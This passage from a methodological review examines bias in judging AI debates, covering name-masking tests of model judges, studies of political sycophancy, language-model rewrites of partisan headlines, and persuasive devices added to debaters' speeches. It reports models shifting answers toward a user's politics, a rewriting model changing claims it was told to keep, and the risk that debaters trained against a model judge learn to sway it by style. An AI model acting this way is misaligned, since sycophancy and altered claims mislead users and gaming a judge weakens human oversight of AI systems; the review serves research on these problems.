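A debate verdict, however, is a choice of side, and the closest equivalent in this experiment is the country that the judge named as better treated. This measure changed more when names were hidden. Among the pairs where Claude named a country, it chose Israel 78% of the time with names visible and 50% with names hidden. The figure for the United States fell from 79% to 54%, for South Korea from 84% to 65%, and for Ukraine from 82% to 72%. The shares moved toward an even balance for 11 of 24 countries, although Claude named the same country in 92% of the 505 pairs where it named one both times.

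These shares come from only 19 to 38 pairs for each pairing of real countries in conflict or tension. Abboud and colleagues add that the judge may have used legitimate knowledge that masking took away, so the change isn't necessarily bias. Still, the agreement of 0.97 understates how much names matter, because the total score measures how unequal two answers are and can stay the same when the judge changes its verdict on which country they favour.

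### Could the judges still tell?

The researchers then asked both judges to pick the two countries in each masked pair from a list of candidates. GLM-4.7 identified both countries in 10% of the pairs from active conflicts and 9% of those from political tensions. When the researchers replaced only the countries' names, it identified both in 45% and 43%.

Claude also named both countries correctly in 10% and 9% of the pairs. In a further 11% of the active-conflict pairs, it named the right two countries but swapped their roles, so it recognised the conflict in about a fifth of those pairs. A judge that knows the text concerns India and Pakistan, but not which is Country X, can't reliably favour either one. Similarly, a judge that knows a debate is between a Republican and a Democrat has learned less than one that also knows which debater is which.

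Given the 45% figure, deleting names may not be enough to remove identity cues from a debate. The scenarios contained few clues, since the places were generic and the year was usually 2028. Many of the clues to the countries must have come from the answers, which referred to real leaders, places and disputes. AI debaters who argue about real policies will leave similar clues.

### The user's identity and the user's opinion

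A model judge can also react to the person who asks for the verdict. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its answers toward a user's views. They separated the group identity a user might reveal from the opinions the user might reveal.

The researchers wrote 450 policy questions and a short, neutral news item for each, then asked 13 models for an opinion on the item under four conditions:

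- **Baseline:** the news item alone.
- **Identity only:** the news item and a profile of the user as a member of one of nine American political groups, such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives".
- **Opinion only:** the news item and a first-person comment that leans left or right but doesn't say who the user is.
- **Identity and opinion:** all three.

Three model judges scored each answer from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right) without seeing the user's profile or comment. The effect of a cue is the change in score from the baseline. Fu and colleagues measured a model's sensitivity by subtracting its shift under left-leaning cues from its shift under right-leaning ones, so a model that moved 5 points right and 4 points left scores 9.

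| Model | Identity only | Opinion only |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

All 13 models shifted toward the politics of the user's group even when the user had expressed no opinion. Most also shifted toward an opinion the user stated, but Kimi shifted away from it. Models that were more sensitive to the user's identity tended to be less sensitive to the user's opinion (rank correlation −0.76).

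The two cues together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects. The average size of the shift with both was between 3.8 and 7.1 points, depending on the model, while the separate shifts added up to between 6.6 and 10.5. When the cues conflicted, the shift sometimes matched the identity. Kimi, for example, moved 6.9 points to the right for a "Committed Conservative" who had expressed a left-leaning opinion.

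These sizes should be treated with caution. The researchers compared the judges' scores with human ratings for only 100 answers, and the correlation was 0.626, so the judges' scores account for about 39% of the variation in the human ratings. All 100 answers came from the condition with both cues, so the check doesn't cover the two conditions that the −0.76 comes from. The model judges also agreed less with one another about shifts in the combined condition, with rank correlations between 0.38 and 0.76. Two of the three judges, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma-4-31B, were among the 13 models being tested, so they scored their own answers.

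The identity cue was also more detailed than a name, since the profile described the group's demographics and politics and the prompt told the model it was writing for this user. Abboud and colleagues tried a sparser cue, "I'm a law student from" one of the two countries, and found little net shift toward the user's country. The shift ranged from 0.03 to 0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1 and was significant for one of the seven models. Legal analysis may also leave less room to please the user than an opinion on the news does.

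None of these identities belongs to a speaker, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of labeling a debater. It does show that stripping the transcript isn't enough if the model judge is told who is asking, because the user's profile could change the verdict by itself. Researchers should leave the profile out or keep it the same for both versions. The experiment also gives a reason to measure the effects of names and partisan content separately for each model judge, since a judge unaffected by one may be very sensitive to the other.

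### What changing only the name leaves out

Germani and Spitale's design is strong because the words are identical, so any difference in ratings beyond the judge's random variation must come from the name. With a model judge, this comparison works for a single statement, whereas Cohen could only compare groups. The name's effect still includes whatever the judge infers from it, such as what a Chinese author ought to think.

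But the method can't show whether a judge reacts to cues in the wording, because the wording never changes. Even if deleting "Republican debater" doesn't change a model judge's verdicts, the judge might still be reacting to the phrase "death tax" in every speech.

How much a model judge picks up about a source's politics from wording probably depends on the text. *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, a 2025 study of how models choose news, reports that they recognise an outlet's politics almost perfectly from its name but struggle to infer it from the articles. It also finds that the models prefer outlets known as left-leaning, rather than left-leaning content. For news, then, removing the name may remove most of the cue. But debate speeches argue openly for a side, and models placed arguments from *Question Time* on the political spectrum fairly well without being told the speaker's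 party.

If names and wording overlap the way identity and opinion did for Fu and colleagues, removing either one alone will understate its effect. Suppose that a party label and partisan phrases each push a model judge toward the same side. The figures show how many points they add to the share of verdicts for that side:

| Invented figures | Label present | Label deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan phrases kept | 14 | 10 |
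| Partisan phrases replaced | 12 | 0 |

Deleting the label from the original transcript changes the verdicts by 4 points, because the judge can still infer most of the same information from the identifying phrases. If those phrases have already been removed, deleting the label changes the verdicts by 12 points. Both figures correctly measure the label's effect, but each is smaller than the 14-point effect of the two cues together.

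## Partisan headlines reworded and reframed

Measuring the effect of wording, which Germani and Spitale held fixed, requires rewriting the text. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) had a language model rewrite opinion headlines in two preregistered experiments. In the first, the model replaced charged words with milder ones, and readers' ratings barely changed. In the second, it recast whole sentences, and the ratings changed, though it is less clear why.

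### Milder words

On 26 April 2025, Feroz and Kunst collected 20 recent headlines about American news, each with a one-sentence teaser, from MSNBC's opinion pages. They asked 121 conservatives how trustworthy the headlines were and kept the ten that scored lowest, with averages between 3.38 and 4.01 on a scale from 1 to 7. These low scores left a lot of room for improvement, and they caution that rewriting milder headlines may have less effect.

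OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote the ten items. It could only replace emotionally charged words with more moderate ones of the same positive or negative sense, with at most two edits per sentence. It had to keep every fact and criticism.

The participants were 176 Republicans. Each read all ten items, with each item shown in either its original or its milder version, chosen at random, for a total of 1,760 trials. They rated how trustworthy the headline was, whether it told the whole story, and how open they were to considering the article's perspective. At the end, they reread the items and rated each one's bias against conservatives.

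| Rating | Change after rewording | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bias against conservatives (0 to 6) | −0.09 | −0.22 to 0.04 |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 7) | +0.05 | −0.07 to 0.17 |
| Tells the whole story (1 to 7) | −0.01 | −0.13 to 0.10 |
| Openness to the perspective (1 to 7) | +0.04 | −0.08 to 0.16 |

None of these changes is significant, and the intervals are fairly narrow. A gain in trust of more than about 0.17 points is unlikely, so the experiment probably didn't miss a large effect. Familiarity with the topic made far more difference, with trust 0.87 points higher for each standard deviation of familiarity.

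Yet a separate group of 100 conservatives who saw both versions side by side did find the milder ones less biased, rating the originals 63.1 out of 100 for bias and the rewrites 59.4. The difference is statistically significant but small. It would be 0.22 points on the 0-to-6 scale that the participants used, right at the edge of the interval in the table. Seeing the versions together also draws attention to the few words that differ, and the participants couldn't make that comparison. A judge who reads a stripped debate transcript can't either, so an editor who checks the two versions side by side may overestimate how much the edits will matter to the judge.

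A word can also be charged without being in-group language. In one of the headlines, o3-mini changed "attack" to "criticism", but "attack" isn't specific to either party and doesn't identify the speaker's side as "death tax" does.

Partisan words seem to affect trust. Dolan (2025), in *More biased = more trustworthy*, describes two experiments by Alexander Walker, Jonathan Fugelsang and Derek Koehler with 1,121 Democrats and Republicans. In the first, a fictional speaker described a political event in liberal, conservative or neutral terms. For example, the speaker might say that a change to voting rules would "expand voting rights" (liberal), "reduce election security" (conservative) or "expand mail-in voting" (neutral). Participants also got a detailed account of the event, which they were told to treat as accurate. They rated speakers who used their own side's terms as more trustworthy,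 moral and open-minded, and speakers who used the other side's terms as less so. Neutral wording earned the most trust across the two parties.

Giving all participants the same factual account is one of the remedies that Dafoe and colleagues proposed for label experiments, so inferences about the facts probably explain less of this result. The second experiment measured opinions of the events themselves. The partisan terms had less effect on these opinions when participants had more detail, though some effect remained.

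The two sets of results are compatible, since softening heated words that either party might use removes little information about who is speaking, while replacing one party's terms removes a good deal. An editor preparing a debate transcript should therefore start from a list of partisan phrases rather than emotional ones. The comparison is loose, however, because Walker and colleagues varied descriptions by fictional speakers, while Feroz and Kunst varied headlines attacking Donald Trump, which still reveal which side they come from after they are softened.

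### Three versions of one headline

For the second experiment, Feroz and Kunst gave o3-mini more freedom. They told it to rephrase each item "in a way that lowers emotional intensity and aligns with a conservative communication style", and let it restructure sentences and use passive constructions. It was still not allowed to add or drop facts.

| Version | Headline | What the White House is doing, according to the teaser |
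|---|---|---|
| Original | "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate" | "targeting making it easier for businesses to discriminate" in hiring |
| Reworded (first experiment) | "Trump's new criticism of the Civil Rights Act is a permission to discriminate" | "aiming at making it easier for businesses to discriminate" in hiring |
| Reframed (second experiment) | "Trump's recent stance on the Civil Rights Act viewed as permitting discrimination" | "intends to simplify hiring regulations", which "could permit" discriminatory practices |

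The original accuses the White House of wanting to make discrimination easier and of succeeding. The reworded version keeps both accusations, but "criticism" is a poor substitute for "attack" because an executive order does more than criticise. The order is almost certainly *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), which Trump signed three days before the researchers collected the headlines. It tells federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules on disparate impact, under which a practice can count as discrimination because of its unequal results, even if nobody intended to discriminate. It also tells the Attorney General to begin repealing or amending regulations under the Civil Rights Act.

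The reframed version changes the accusations. "Viewed as" attributes the charge to unnamed people instead of stating it directly, and "could permit" turns an outcome into a possibility. In the new version, the White House's aim is to simplify regulations rather than to make discrimination easier, and discrimination is only a possible side effect.

Feroz and Kunst describe "simplify hiring regulations" as the policy's stated purpose, but the order never mentions simplifying anything. Its stated purpose is to end disparate-impact liability, which it claims has kept employers from hiring on "merit and skill". Perhaps the new teaser is fairer to the White House than the original, which attributes to the administration a motive it denies in the order. If so, the model has corrected an argument, which is different from removing a cue.

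Such attribution would also weaken a debate speech, as with the moral premise in the estate-tax example. The worked examples in the second prompt showed o3-mini how to make such edits. One changed a headline warning that nobody is safe from "a lawless White House" into a report that concerns are growing over unlawful actions.

### What readers thought of the reframed headlines

The second experiment took place in late July 2025 with the same ten items and a new sample of 176 conservatives and 172 liberals, who completed 3,480 trials. Conservatives rated the rewritten headlines 0.37 points more trustworthy than the originals, 0.34 points less biased against conservatives, and 0.15 points more complete. These changes are modest, since 0.37 points is about 6% of the trust scale's range, but they are much larger than those in the first experiment.

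Feroz and Kunst checked whether liberals would object to having their own side's headlines toned down, and found no backlash. Liberals trusted the reframed headlines 0.16 points more than the originals and didn't rate them lower on any measure. Their ratings of bias didn't change, but they were asked about bias against liberals, and a left-leaning outlet's headlines presumably contain little of that. Openness to the article's perspective rose by 0.19 points across the whole sample. The gain seemed larger among conservatives, but the difference between the groups just missed significance (p = 0.054).

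People may also be more willing to rate a reframed headline favorably in private than to share it publicly. PsyPost's *Liberals hesitate to share progressive causes framed with conservative moral language* covers research on whether people will publicly share messages for causes they support when those messages use the other side's moral language. Gamez-Djokic, one of the researchers, explains that sharing a message can signal the sharer's values and identity as well as agreement. A liberal could therefore trust a reframed headline but not want to share it. Debate judges usually give their verdicts privately, so private ratings are probably the better guide to their judgments.

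The study's questions fit debate less well. Feroz and Kunst measured whether readers would take a headline seriously, not whether it changed their minds about the policy. Hedging can make a claim easier to take seriously but less persuasive. A judge may believe that an order "could permit" discrimination and still see less reason to oppose it than if it certainly would. In a debate, the opponent would also ask who holds the reported view. No opponent challenges a headline, and readers who see only the headline can't check whether the article makes the stronger claim.

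### Framing or a weaker claim

Feroz and Kunst conclude that readers perceive bias mainly in how an argument frames an issue and much less in its individual words. On this reading, the milder headlines failed because they kept the same frame. The difference between the two experiments is unlikely to be due to chance, since the gains in trust among conservatives, 0.05 and 0.37, are nearly four standard errors apart. However, the experiments used different samples of readers, three months apart.

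The researchers present the two prompts as differing only in whether the model may alter the rhetorical framing. But the second prompt also asked for a conservative style, and its examples taught the model to attribute and hedge. Either change could have raised conservatives' trust, since a weaker claim is easier to believe and a conservative style may sound more like the reader's own side. If the style raised trust in this way, the rewrite added identity cues instead of removing them.

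If readers trust a headline to the extent that they think it is true, a weaker claim can produce the observed pattern without any identity cue.

| Invented figures | Order licenses discrimination | Some think it could permit discrimination | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative reader | 10% | 50% | +40 points |
| Liberal reader | 70% | 90% | +20 points |

Both readers rightly find the second claim more credible, because it is true in many more circumstances. The conservative's trust rises more because she started with more doubt. In the experiment, too, both groups' trust rose, and conservatives' rose about twice as much. So neither the absence of a backlash nor the larger effect on conservatives shows whether the reframing removed a partisan cue.

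To separate the explanations, researchers would have to vary the strength of the accusation and the style independently. These invented headlines show how:

| | Accusation asserted | Accusation attributed and hedged |
|---|---|---|
| **MSNBC's style** | Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate | Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act could be a license to discriminate, critics say |
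| **Conservative style** | Trump's new order on the Civil Rights Act betrays equal treatment and lets employers discriminate | Trump's new order on the Civil Rights Act could betray equal treatment and let employers discriminate, critics say |

The second experiment compared something like the top-left cell with something like the bottom-right one, so it couldn't separate the effect of the weaker claim from that of the conservative style. If conservatives trust the top-right headline about as much as the bottom-right one, the weaker claim explains the gain. If they trust the bottom-left headline about as much, the style explains it. Liberals' trust provides a further check, because a weaker claim should raise it too, while a conservative style should leave it unchanged or lower it.

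Researchers would need a third condition in neutral language to learn whether a conservative style works by removing the other side's cues or by adding the reader's own. They should also include a plain paraphrase as a control.

*When AI Rewrites the News* (2026), by Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues, varied sentiment and framing separately. It used a language model to rewrite real news articles with neutral or extreme sentiment and balanced or one-sided framing. About 180 Americans read the four kinds of article, and another 45 served as a baseline group. The balanced articles presumably also contained different information from the one-sided ones, so a study using this design would still need to check the claims in each version. With about 45 people per version, the design could reliably detect only fairly large effects. Feroz and Kunst needed thousands of ratings to measure changes of a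 third of a point.

### Whether the claims survived

Feroz and Kunst checked for changes in meaning. In each experiment, a separate group of conservatives (87 in the first and 88 in the second) compared the two versions of the headlines. They rated how similar the versions were in meaning (7 meant identical) and marked whether any factual claim had been added, removed or changed.

| | Reworded | Reframed |
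|---|---|---|
| Similarity of meaning (1 to 7) | 5.74 | 5.31 |
| Judgments that a factual claim had changed | 24.0% | 38.1% |

Raters found a changed claim in 24.0% of judgments even when the model had only swapped words. Some of these may be false alarms, because raters asked to look for changes tend to find them. The researchers could have estimated the false alarms by including a few pairs with no substantive differences. Without that baseline, the increase to 38.1% for the rewrite that moved readers is more informative than either figure alone, and it confirms that this rewrite altered more claims.

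All the raters were conservatives, which is a weakness for these headlines. A conservative who never believed that the order licensed discrimination may not mind, or even notice, that the rewrite only reports the accusation. Liberal raters might have found more changes. Checking each rewrite against a list of the original's claims, as in the estate-tax example, would also have shown which claims changed.

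The researchers argue that shifts in meaning didn't drive their results, because the effects stayed the same when they added each pair's average similarity rating to the analysis. But that adjustment couldn't have changed the effects much, because readers saw either version of each item at random, and the original and the rewrite share the same rating. The rating can help explain why some items earn more trust than others, but not why a rewrite earns more trust than its original. Testing whether trust rose most for the items whose meaning changed most would address the question, though the test would be weak with only ten items.

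They also checked how natural the rewrites looked. Conservatives who saw a single version of a headline rated how likely they were to come across it online, and the originals and rewrites scored about the same in both experiments. So awkward wording probably doesn't explain the results, despite the odd phrase "a permission to discriminate".

Changed claims are a known risk when a model edits the news. *Pitfalls of Conversational LLMs on News Debiasing* (2024) evaluated three conversational models with a checklist based on what news editors look for. None was perfect, and some, including ChatGPT, made unnecessary changes that could affect the author's style and create misinformation. Those models are old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. But o3-mini may not have disobeyed much in the reframed headline, because it was told to preserve the facts, lower the intensity and suit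 conservative readers, which is hard to do all at once with an accusation like this one.

### Simulated readers

Feroz and Kunst also asked whether a language model could have predicted these results. For each human participant they created a simulated reader, by giving o3-mini that person's age, gender, race, familiarity with each topic, and scores for trust in the media, flexible thinking and identification with their political group. The simulated reader then rated the same versions of the same headlines. These are the changes among conservatives, human and simulated:

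| Rating | People, reworded | o3-mini, reworded | People, reframed | o3-mini, reframed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | −0.09 | −0.44 | −0.38 | −0.96 |
| Trustworthiness | +0.05 | +0.27 | +0.41 | +0.50 |
| Whole story | −0.01 | +0.25 | +0.19 | +0.48 |
| Openness | +0.04 | +0.29 | +0.32 | +0.53 |

(The figures for the reframed headlines come from an analysis that fitted people and simulated readers together, so the human ones differ slightly from those given earlier.)

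For the reworded headlines, the simulated readers responded to edits that made no detectable difference to people. The researchers repeated the simulation with GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, o3, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5, and all six models, including the original one, predicted clear improvements on all four ratings. Anyone who had relied on these predictions would have reported a strong result that had replicated five times. But the six results aren't independent evidence, because the models all come from OpenAI and probably learned similar ideas about what makes a text biased.

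The simulations did better with the reframed headlines. They got the direction right for conservatives on every rating. The estimate from o3-mini was close for trust, but it overestimated the changes in perceived bias and completeness by a factor of about two and a half. GPT-5, the newest of the six models, overestimated the most on three of the four ratings. Three models (o3, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o) also predicted that the reframing would put liberals off, but it didn't.

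All six models also wrongly predicted that the reframed headlines would gain the most trust among people who identified strongly with their political group. Identification made no significant difference among the human readers, but trust in the media did. Reframing raised trust in the headlines by 0.36 points among people with little trust in the media and by 0.17 among those with a lot, perhaps because those who already trusted the media had fewer objections to the originals. Among o3-mini's simulated conservatives, the gain instead increased with media trust, from 0.39 points at low trust to 0.70 at high.

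One explanation is that a model told it is a conservative with a certain identity score treats that score as important because nothing else in the prompt describes the person so directly. Real readers also respond to other things, such as what they have already read about the subject. Each standard deviation of familiarity was associated with 0.87 more points of trust among people in the first experiment but 0.03 among the readers o3-mini simulated, although the model had each person's familiarity ratings.

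This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to run the debate test on model judges and apply the results to people. A verdict gap among models playing partisans could come from a sensitivity to wording that real partisans don't share. But the model judges that Carro and colleagues tested were harder to persuade than people. Because the errors go in both directions, researchers can't correct a model's result just by scaling it up or down.

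But if a model will give the real verdicts, for example in training AI debaters, its own reactions are the ones to measure, whether or not people share them. If the judge resembled o3-mini's simulated readers, training could reward a debater for toning down its vocabulary without improving its argument. The headline experiments don't show that a judge instructed to be neutral would react this way, because every simulated reader had a political identity.

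Models may still help researchers choose which rewrites to test on people. O3-mini correctly predicted that reframing would have more effect than rewording, and that conservatives would respond more than liberals. But researchers relying on it alone would also have accepted the reworded headlines, which made no difference when tested on 176 Republicans.

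## Adding a persuasive device to one side of a debate

The MSNBC experiments tested headlines, so they can't show how a change of style fares when another speaker argues back. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer to testing this. It reverses the stripping test by adding a persuasive device to one side of a plain AI debate and checking whether human judges move toward that side. The devices have nothing to do with party, but much of the method would suit identity cues.

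### Four mysteries and two plans

The debates concern four short detective stories from *True Detective* (2022), a collection of 191 puzzles from a website whose readers solve 47% of them on average. In one story, a hostess leaves a diamond necklace on her bed during a party, and it disappears. The thief is Fiona Duncan, whose pointed heels dent thick carpet. Colonel Barrow wears a baggy suit with large pockets. Liu and colleagues made him the rival suspect because the site's readers suspected him most after Fiona. One debater accuses Fiona and the other accuses the colonel.

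Each debate has six turns. Both debaters retell the story, then each argues that one suspect is guilty, and finally each rebuts the other's accusation. The judges read only the debate, never the story.

The debaters followed two sets of instructions. A content plan fixed the facts, the conclusion and the purpose of each sentence. In the argument turn, for example, the debater had to say who was guilty, give the incriminating facts and explain why they mattered, in that order. A style plan controlled how the debater connected those facts to the conclusion but could not change the facts, the order of the sentences or the degree of certainty.

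To add a device, the researchers had a language model write new turns for one debater and left the opponent's turns unchanged. They could do this because each debater replied to a fixed statement of the other side's claims and never saw the other's wording.

The examples in this table are invented:

| Device | What the debater does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Argues plainly | Fiona's heels dent thick carpet, so marks in the bedroom would place her beside the necklace. |
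| Jargon | Uses technical terms for ordinary facts | Impression evidence would establish the suspect's proximity to the asset. |
| Fallacy | Repeats one kind of faulty reasoning | Either Fiona made the marks or nobody entered the bedroom at all. |
| Anchoring | Treats an opening point as the standard for everything later | The colonel's pockets don't alter the central fact, which is the marks in the carpet. |
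| Verbosity | Adds a second reason | Fiona also had a purse, which could have hidden the necklace. |

Every story has one baseline debate without a device. Each of the four devices then appears on each of the two sides in two variants, which makes

> 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates

### The 8.6-point shift

Four hundred people judged one debate each and earned a 50-cent bonus if they picked the side that accused the real culprit. The researchers excluded 31 of them, 29 for reading faster than 400 words a minute, a limit that the preregistered plan hadn't mentioned. These are the verdicts of the other 369:

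| Debate | Judges | Picked side A |
|---|---|---|
| No device | 72 | 70.8% |
| Device on side A | 148 | 66.9% |
| Device on side B | 149 | 49.7% |

Liu and colleagues estimated the effect with a signed regression, in which a single variable X records where the device is. It equals +1 if side A has the device, −1 if side B has it, and 0 if neither does. The model is

> log-odds of picking side A = α + βX

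Here α is the judges' general leaning toward side A, which always spoke first, and β is the effect of the device. The estimates were 0.448 for α and 0.366 for β, so the predicted chance that judges pick side A is 69.3% when it has the device and 52.0% when its opponent does. Switching sides removes the device from one debater and adds it to the other, so the effect of a single device is half the difference, or 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2).

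The regression assumes that a device helps side A as much as it helps side B, but the raw figures differ. Compared with the baseline, a device on side B lowered side A's share by 21.1 points, while a device on side A coincided with a 3.9-point drop in that share. Only 72 people judged the baseline debates, so the baseline share is uncertain by about ten points either way and the asymmetry could be due to chance. The average of 21.1 and −3.9 is also 8.6, because averaging the two effects cancels out the baseline. But a study that added devices only to side A would have found no benefit, while one that added them only to side B would have found an effect more than twice the average. A stripping test that compares originals with stripped versions depends just as heavily on its baseline, which is one reason to recruit many more judges for it.

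None of the devices had a significant effect by itself:

| Device | Shift toward the side with the device | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacy | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |

The four devices did not differ significantly (p = 0.956). But with fewer than 80 judges per device, the test could reliably detect only a gap of about 20 points or more between two devices.

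Judges were right in 37 of the 72 baseline debates and 153 of the 297 manipulated ones, about 51% in both cases. Accuracy stayed the same because the devices supported the true accusation about as often as the false one. Accuracy was also no better than chance, so these debates left most judges unsure, and unsure judges may be the easiest to sway with style. Partisans with firm views on the estate tax might react less to jargon.

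### Who spoke first

The researchers also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when that side spoke second. Contrary to their claim, the balanced design doesn't rule out other explanations, because the speaking order never varied within a story. The culprit's accuser spoke first in the stories about the necklace and a missing quarterback, and second in those about a briefcase and a school trophy. The comparison is therefore also between two pairs of stories, and the stories differed a lot in difficulty. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 72% on the quarterback to 29% on the briefcase.

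This doesn't affect the 8.6 points, since each device appeared on both sides of every story. But measuring how much order matters requires presenting the same debate in both orders. Carro and colleagues generated each debate both ways for their study of human judges. In their earlier debates on moral dilemmas, which a model judged, they found that the second speaker had the advantage when the debaters took turns.

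### What the judges noticed

After giving their verdicts, the judges answered a questionnaire about whether they had noticed biased debating, meaning features of style or reasoning that might sway them. In the manipulated debates, 55% said they had, compared with 49% in the baseline debates, which contained no device. Only 30% of judges in the manipulated debates could say which side had the device, and 11% could say what it was.

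The judges' written comments were even less revealing. Of 194 comments on manipulated debates, 13 alluded to a bias and 19 mentioned some other flaw in the reasoning. The 13 judges who alluded to a bias chose the side with the device about as often as those who mentioned neither. Like Cohen's students, the judges mostly couldn't report what had influenced them.

One judge admitted a personal bias. The thief in the briefcase story is a reserved train porter, and the judge wrote "I can identify with porter 3's demeanor" before picking the wrong side. One comment is weak evidence, but this judge seems to have reacted as partisans may when a speaker sounds like them.

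The 88 judges who named the right side as biased chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who recognise a device may discount the argument. Judges chose a side before they were asked about bias, so another possible explanation is that they were more willing to call a side biased after rejecting it.

### Debates that had already moved a model

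Liu and colleagues screened the debates before showing them to people. A model scored each side for quality, and both sides needed at least 27 points out of 30. Six models then judged the debates, and a manipulated debate stayed in the study only if at least one model switched to the side with the device and none switched away from it. The 8.6 points therefore come from debates in which the device had already swayed at least one model.

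The screen removed every debate in which no model verdict switched, which guaranteed a shift of at least one verdict in six, or 17 points, among the models. On the 64 manipulated debates, the models switched 97 of 384 verdicts, a shift of 25 points and about three times the shift among people. Because of the screen, these figures can't replace the comparison of human and model judges that the researchers preregistered but left out.

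The screen used only the models' verdicts, so it can't have created a false effect by selecting debates where the human judges happened to be swayed. But people judged only the debates that passed, so we can't tell from this experiment whether an ordinary jargon-laden speech would sway them, or whether the models were good at picking the speeches that would. The headline experiments give some reason to doubt that the models were good at this, because simulated readers there responded to rewording that real readers ignored.

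The selection may be fairly realistic for training, because a debater that learns from a model judge will also keep whatever swayed that judge and drop the rest. The estimate may therefore be closer to the effect of devices that remain after training than to the effect of devices in general.

### Devices that changed the argument

Planning content and style separately is supposed to hold the argument constant while the style varies, but two of the devices required changes to the content plan. Anchoring put a chosen interpretation of the evidence at the start of the argument and repeated it in the rebuttal. Verbosity added a second reason with its own facts. A judge who reads that Fiona's heels dent carpets and that she carried a purse has more evidence against her than one who reads only about the heels. It is reasonable for that judge to move toward her accuser's side, so calling the shift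 a bias toward long speeches seems wrong.

Other research suggests that extra claims persuade people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with elite competitive debaters in conversations about British policy. The AI wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and shifted opinions by 4.6 points more. When the researchers held the AI to about 51 words per message at human writing speed, its lead over the same debaters, who by then had received extra coaching, fell from 4.1 points to zero. Because that limit covered speed as well as length, the result doesn't isolate the effect of the number of claims. But *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) linked the number of claims in an AI's messages to how persuasive the messages were.

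The fallacies nominally fit the style plan, but they also affect the argument. For example, a debater who says there are only two possible explanations is making a false claim. By the researchers' own definition, only jargon adds no evidence or reasoning, and its estimated effect is 7.2 points, with an interval that includes zero. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that a debater can gain by changing how it argues, but weak evidence that judges respond to style when the argument is the same.

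Keeping the opponent's turns fixed probably made the devices more effective. The model wrote those turns for the baseline debate, so they presumably don't answer the second reason, and the opponent couldn't expose a false dilemma or ask what a piece of jargon meant. Irving and colleagues' case for debate depends on refutation, which this design mostly prevents. Liu and colleagues write that presentation can sway judges "even when an opposing side has the opportunity to respond", but the opponents in their debates could respond only to the content in the plan.

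### From jargon to "death tax"

In the estate-tax debate, the content plan would be the list of claims that the editor drew up before editing either speech. The style plan would specify whether to write "death tax" or "the federal tax on assets left at death". A model could write both versions from the same list. Because neither would be a rewrite of the other, this should reduce unrequested changes. If the opposing speech also stayed the same, any difference in verdicts would have to come from the speech that varied.

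But using two plans separates style from content only as well as the people writing the plans can. The false implication in "death tax" is a problem for them, as it was for the editor. If the content plan leaves it out, the partisan version contains an extra claim, much as the verbose debaters' arguments did.

Liu and colleagues added every device to the true accusation and to the false one, so they could separate the effect of the device from the effect of the truth. A political version would give one party's language to each position in turn, as Cohen paired each party with each policy. This works for jargon, which suits any position, but not for "death tax", because a speaker who uses the phrase while defending the tax has conceded part of the argument. "Fellow patriots" could open either speech, although a judge might find it out of character in one of them.

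The regression would need a change as well. Jargon presumably pulls most judges in the same direction, so a single β can describe them all, but the opposite pulls of a partisan phrase could cancel out in it. Researchers could instead set X to +1 when a cue should draw that particular judge toward side A and −1 when it should push the judge away:

| Republican phrase on | Right-leaning judge | Left-leaning judge |
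|---|---|---|
| Side A | +1 | −1 |
| Side B | −1 | +1 |

With this coding, β measures how strongly judges favour their own side's language. Estimating it requires knowing each judge's politics before the debate. Liu and colleagues asked about age, education and experience with debates and detective stories, but not about politics, which was irrelevant to their case about a stolen necklace. Only 35 of their 400 participants lived in the United States. Carro and colleagues asked their judges beforehand which answer they believed and how confident they were, and researchers could ask the same questions in a political test.

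The same five researchers considered cues closer to identity in *A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate*. They proposed recording who each speaker is and how credible each cited author is, to study the halo effect, in which a good impression of a person influences how others judge what that person says. The experiment includes only one of the five biases in that proposal, anchoring.

Researchers can calculate the 8.6-point figure without knowing the culprit, because the regression uses only the position of the device and the side the judge picked. They could calculate the same figure for a debate about the estate tax, although they couldn't pay judges a bonus for the right answer. Knowing the culprit helps them interpret the figure. A judge who accuses Colonel Barrow because his accuser sounded like a forensic expert has made a mistake, whatever else the device changed in the speech.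 If a judge turns against the estate tax after reading "death tax", nobody can mark that as a mistake, so researchers would have to show that both versions made the same argument before calling the shift an effect of identity.

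## Correcting for the rewriter's own changes

Anyone who starts from a finished transcript, instead of writing both versions from one content plan, has to rewrite it. A language model told to remove party names and slogans will usually also fix typos, smooth clumsy sentences and make the text longer or shorter. If the verdicts then change, the judges may be reacting to these other changes and not to the missing cues.

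*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) presents a correction for studies of reward models, which score text as a stand-in for human preference. Developers train language models on these scores, so they need to know which features of a text raise them. One way to find out is to have a language model change a single feature and compare the scores before and after. When the researchers had GPT-4o do this, it also fixed typos, even though they had told it to change nothing else.

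They also asked GPT-4o to reverse its own edits. If changing a text's sentiment from positive to negative had altered only the sentiment, changing it back should have restored the original scores. On a set of chatbot answers, the scores after the reversal differed from the originals.

### Comparing two rewrites

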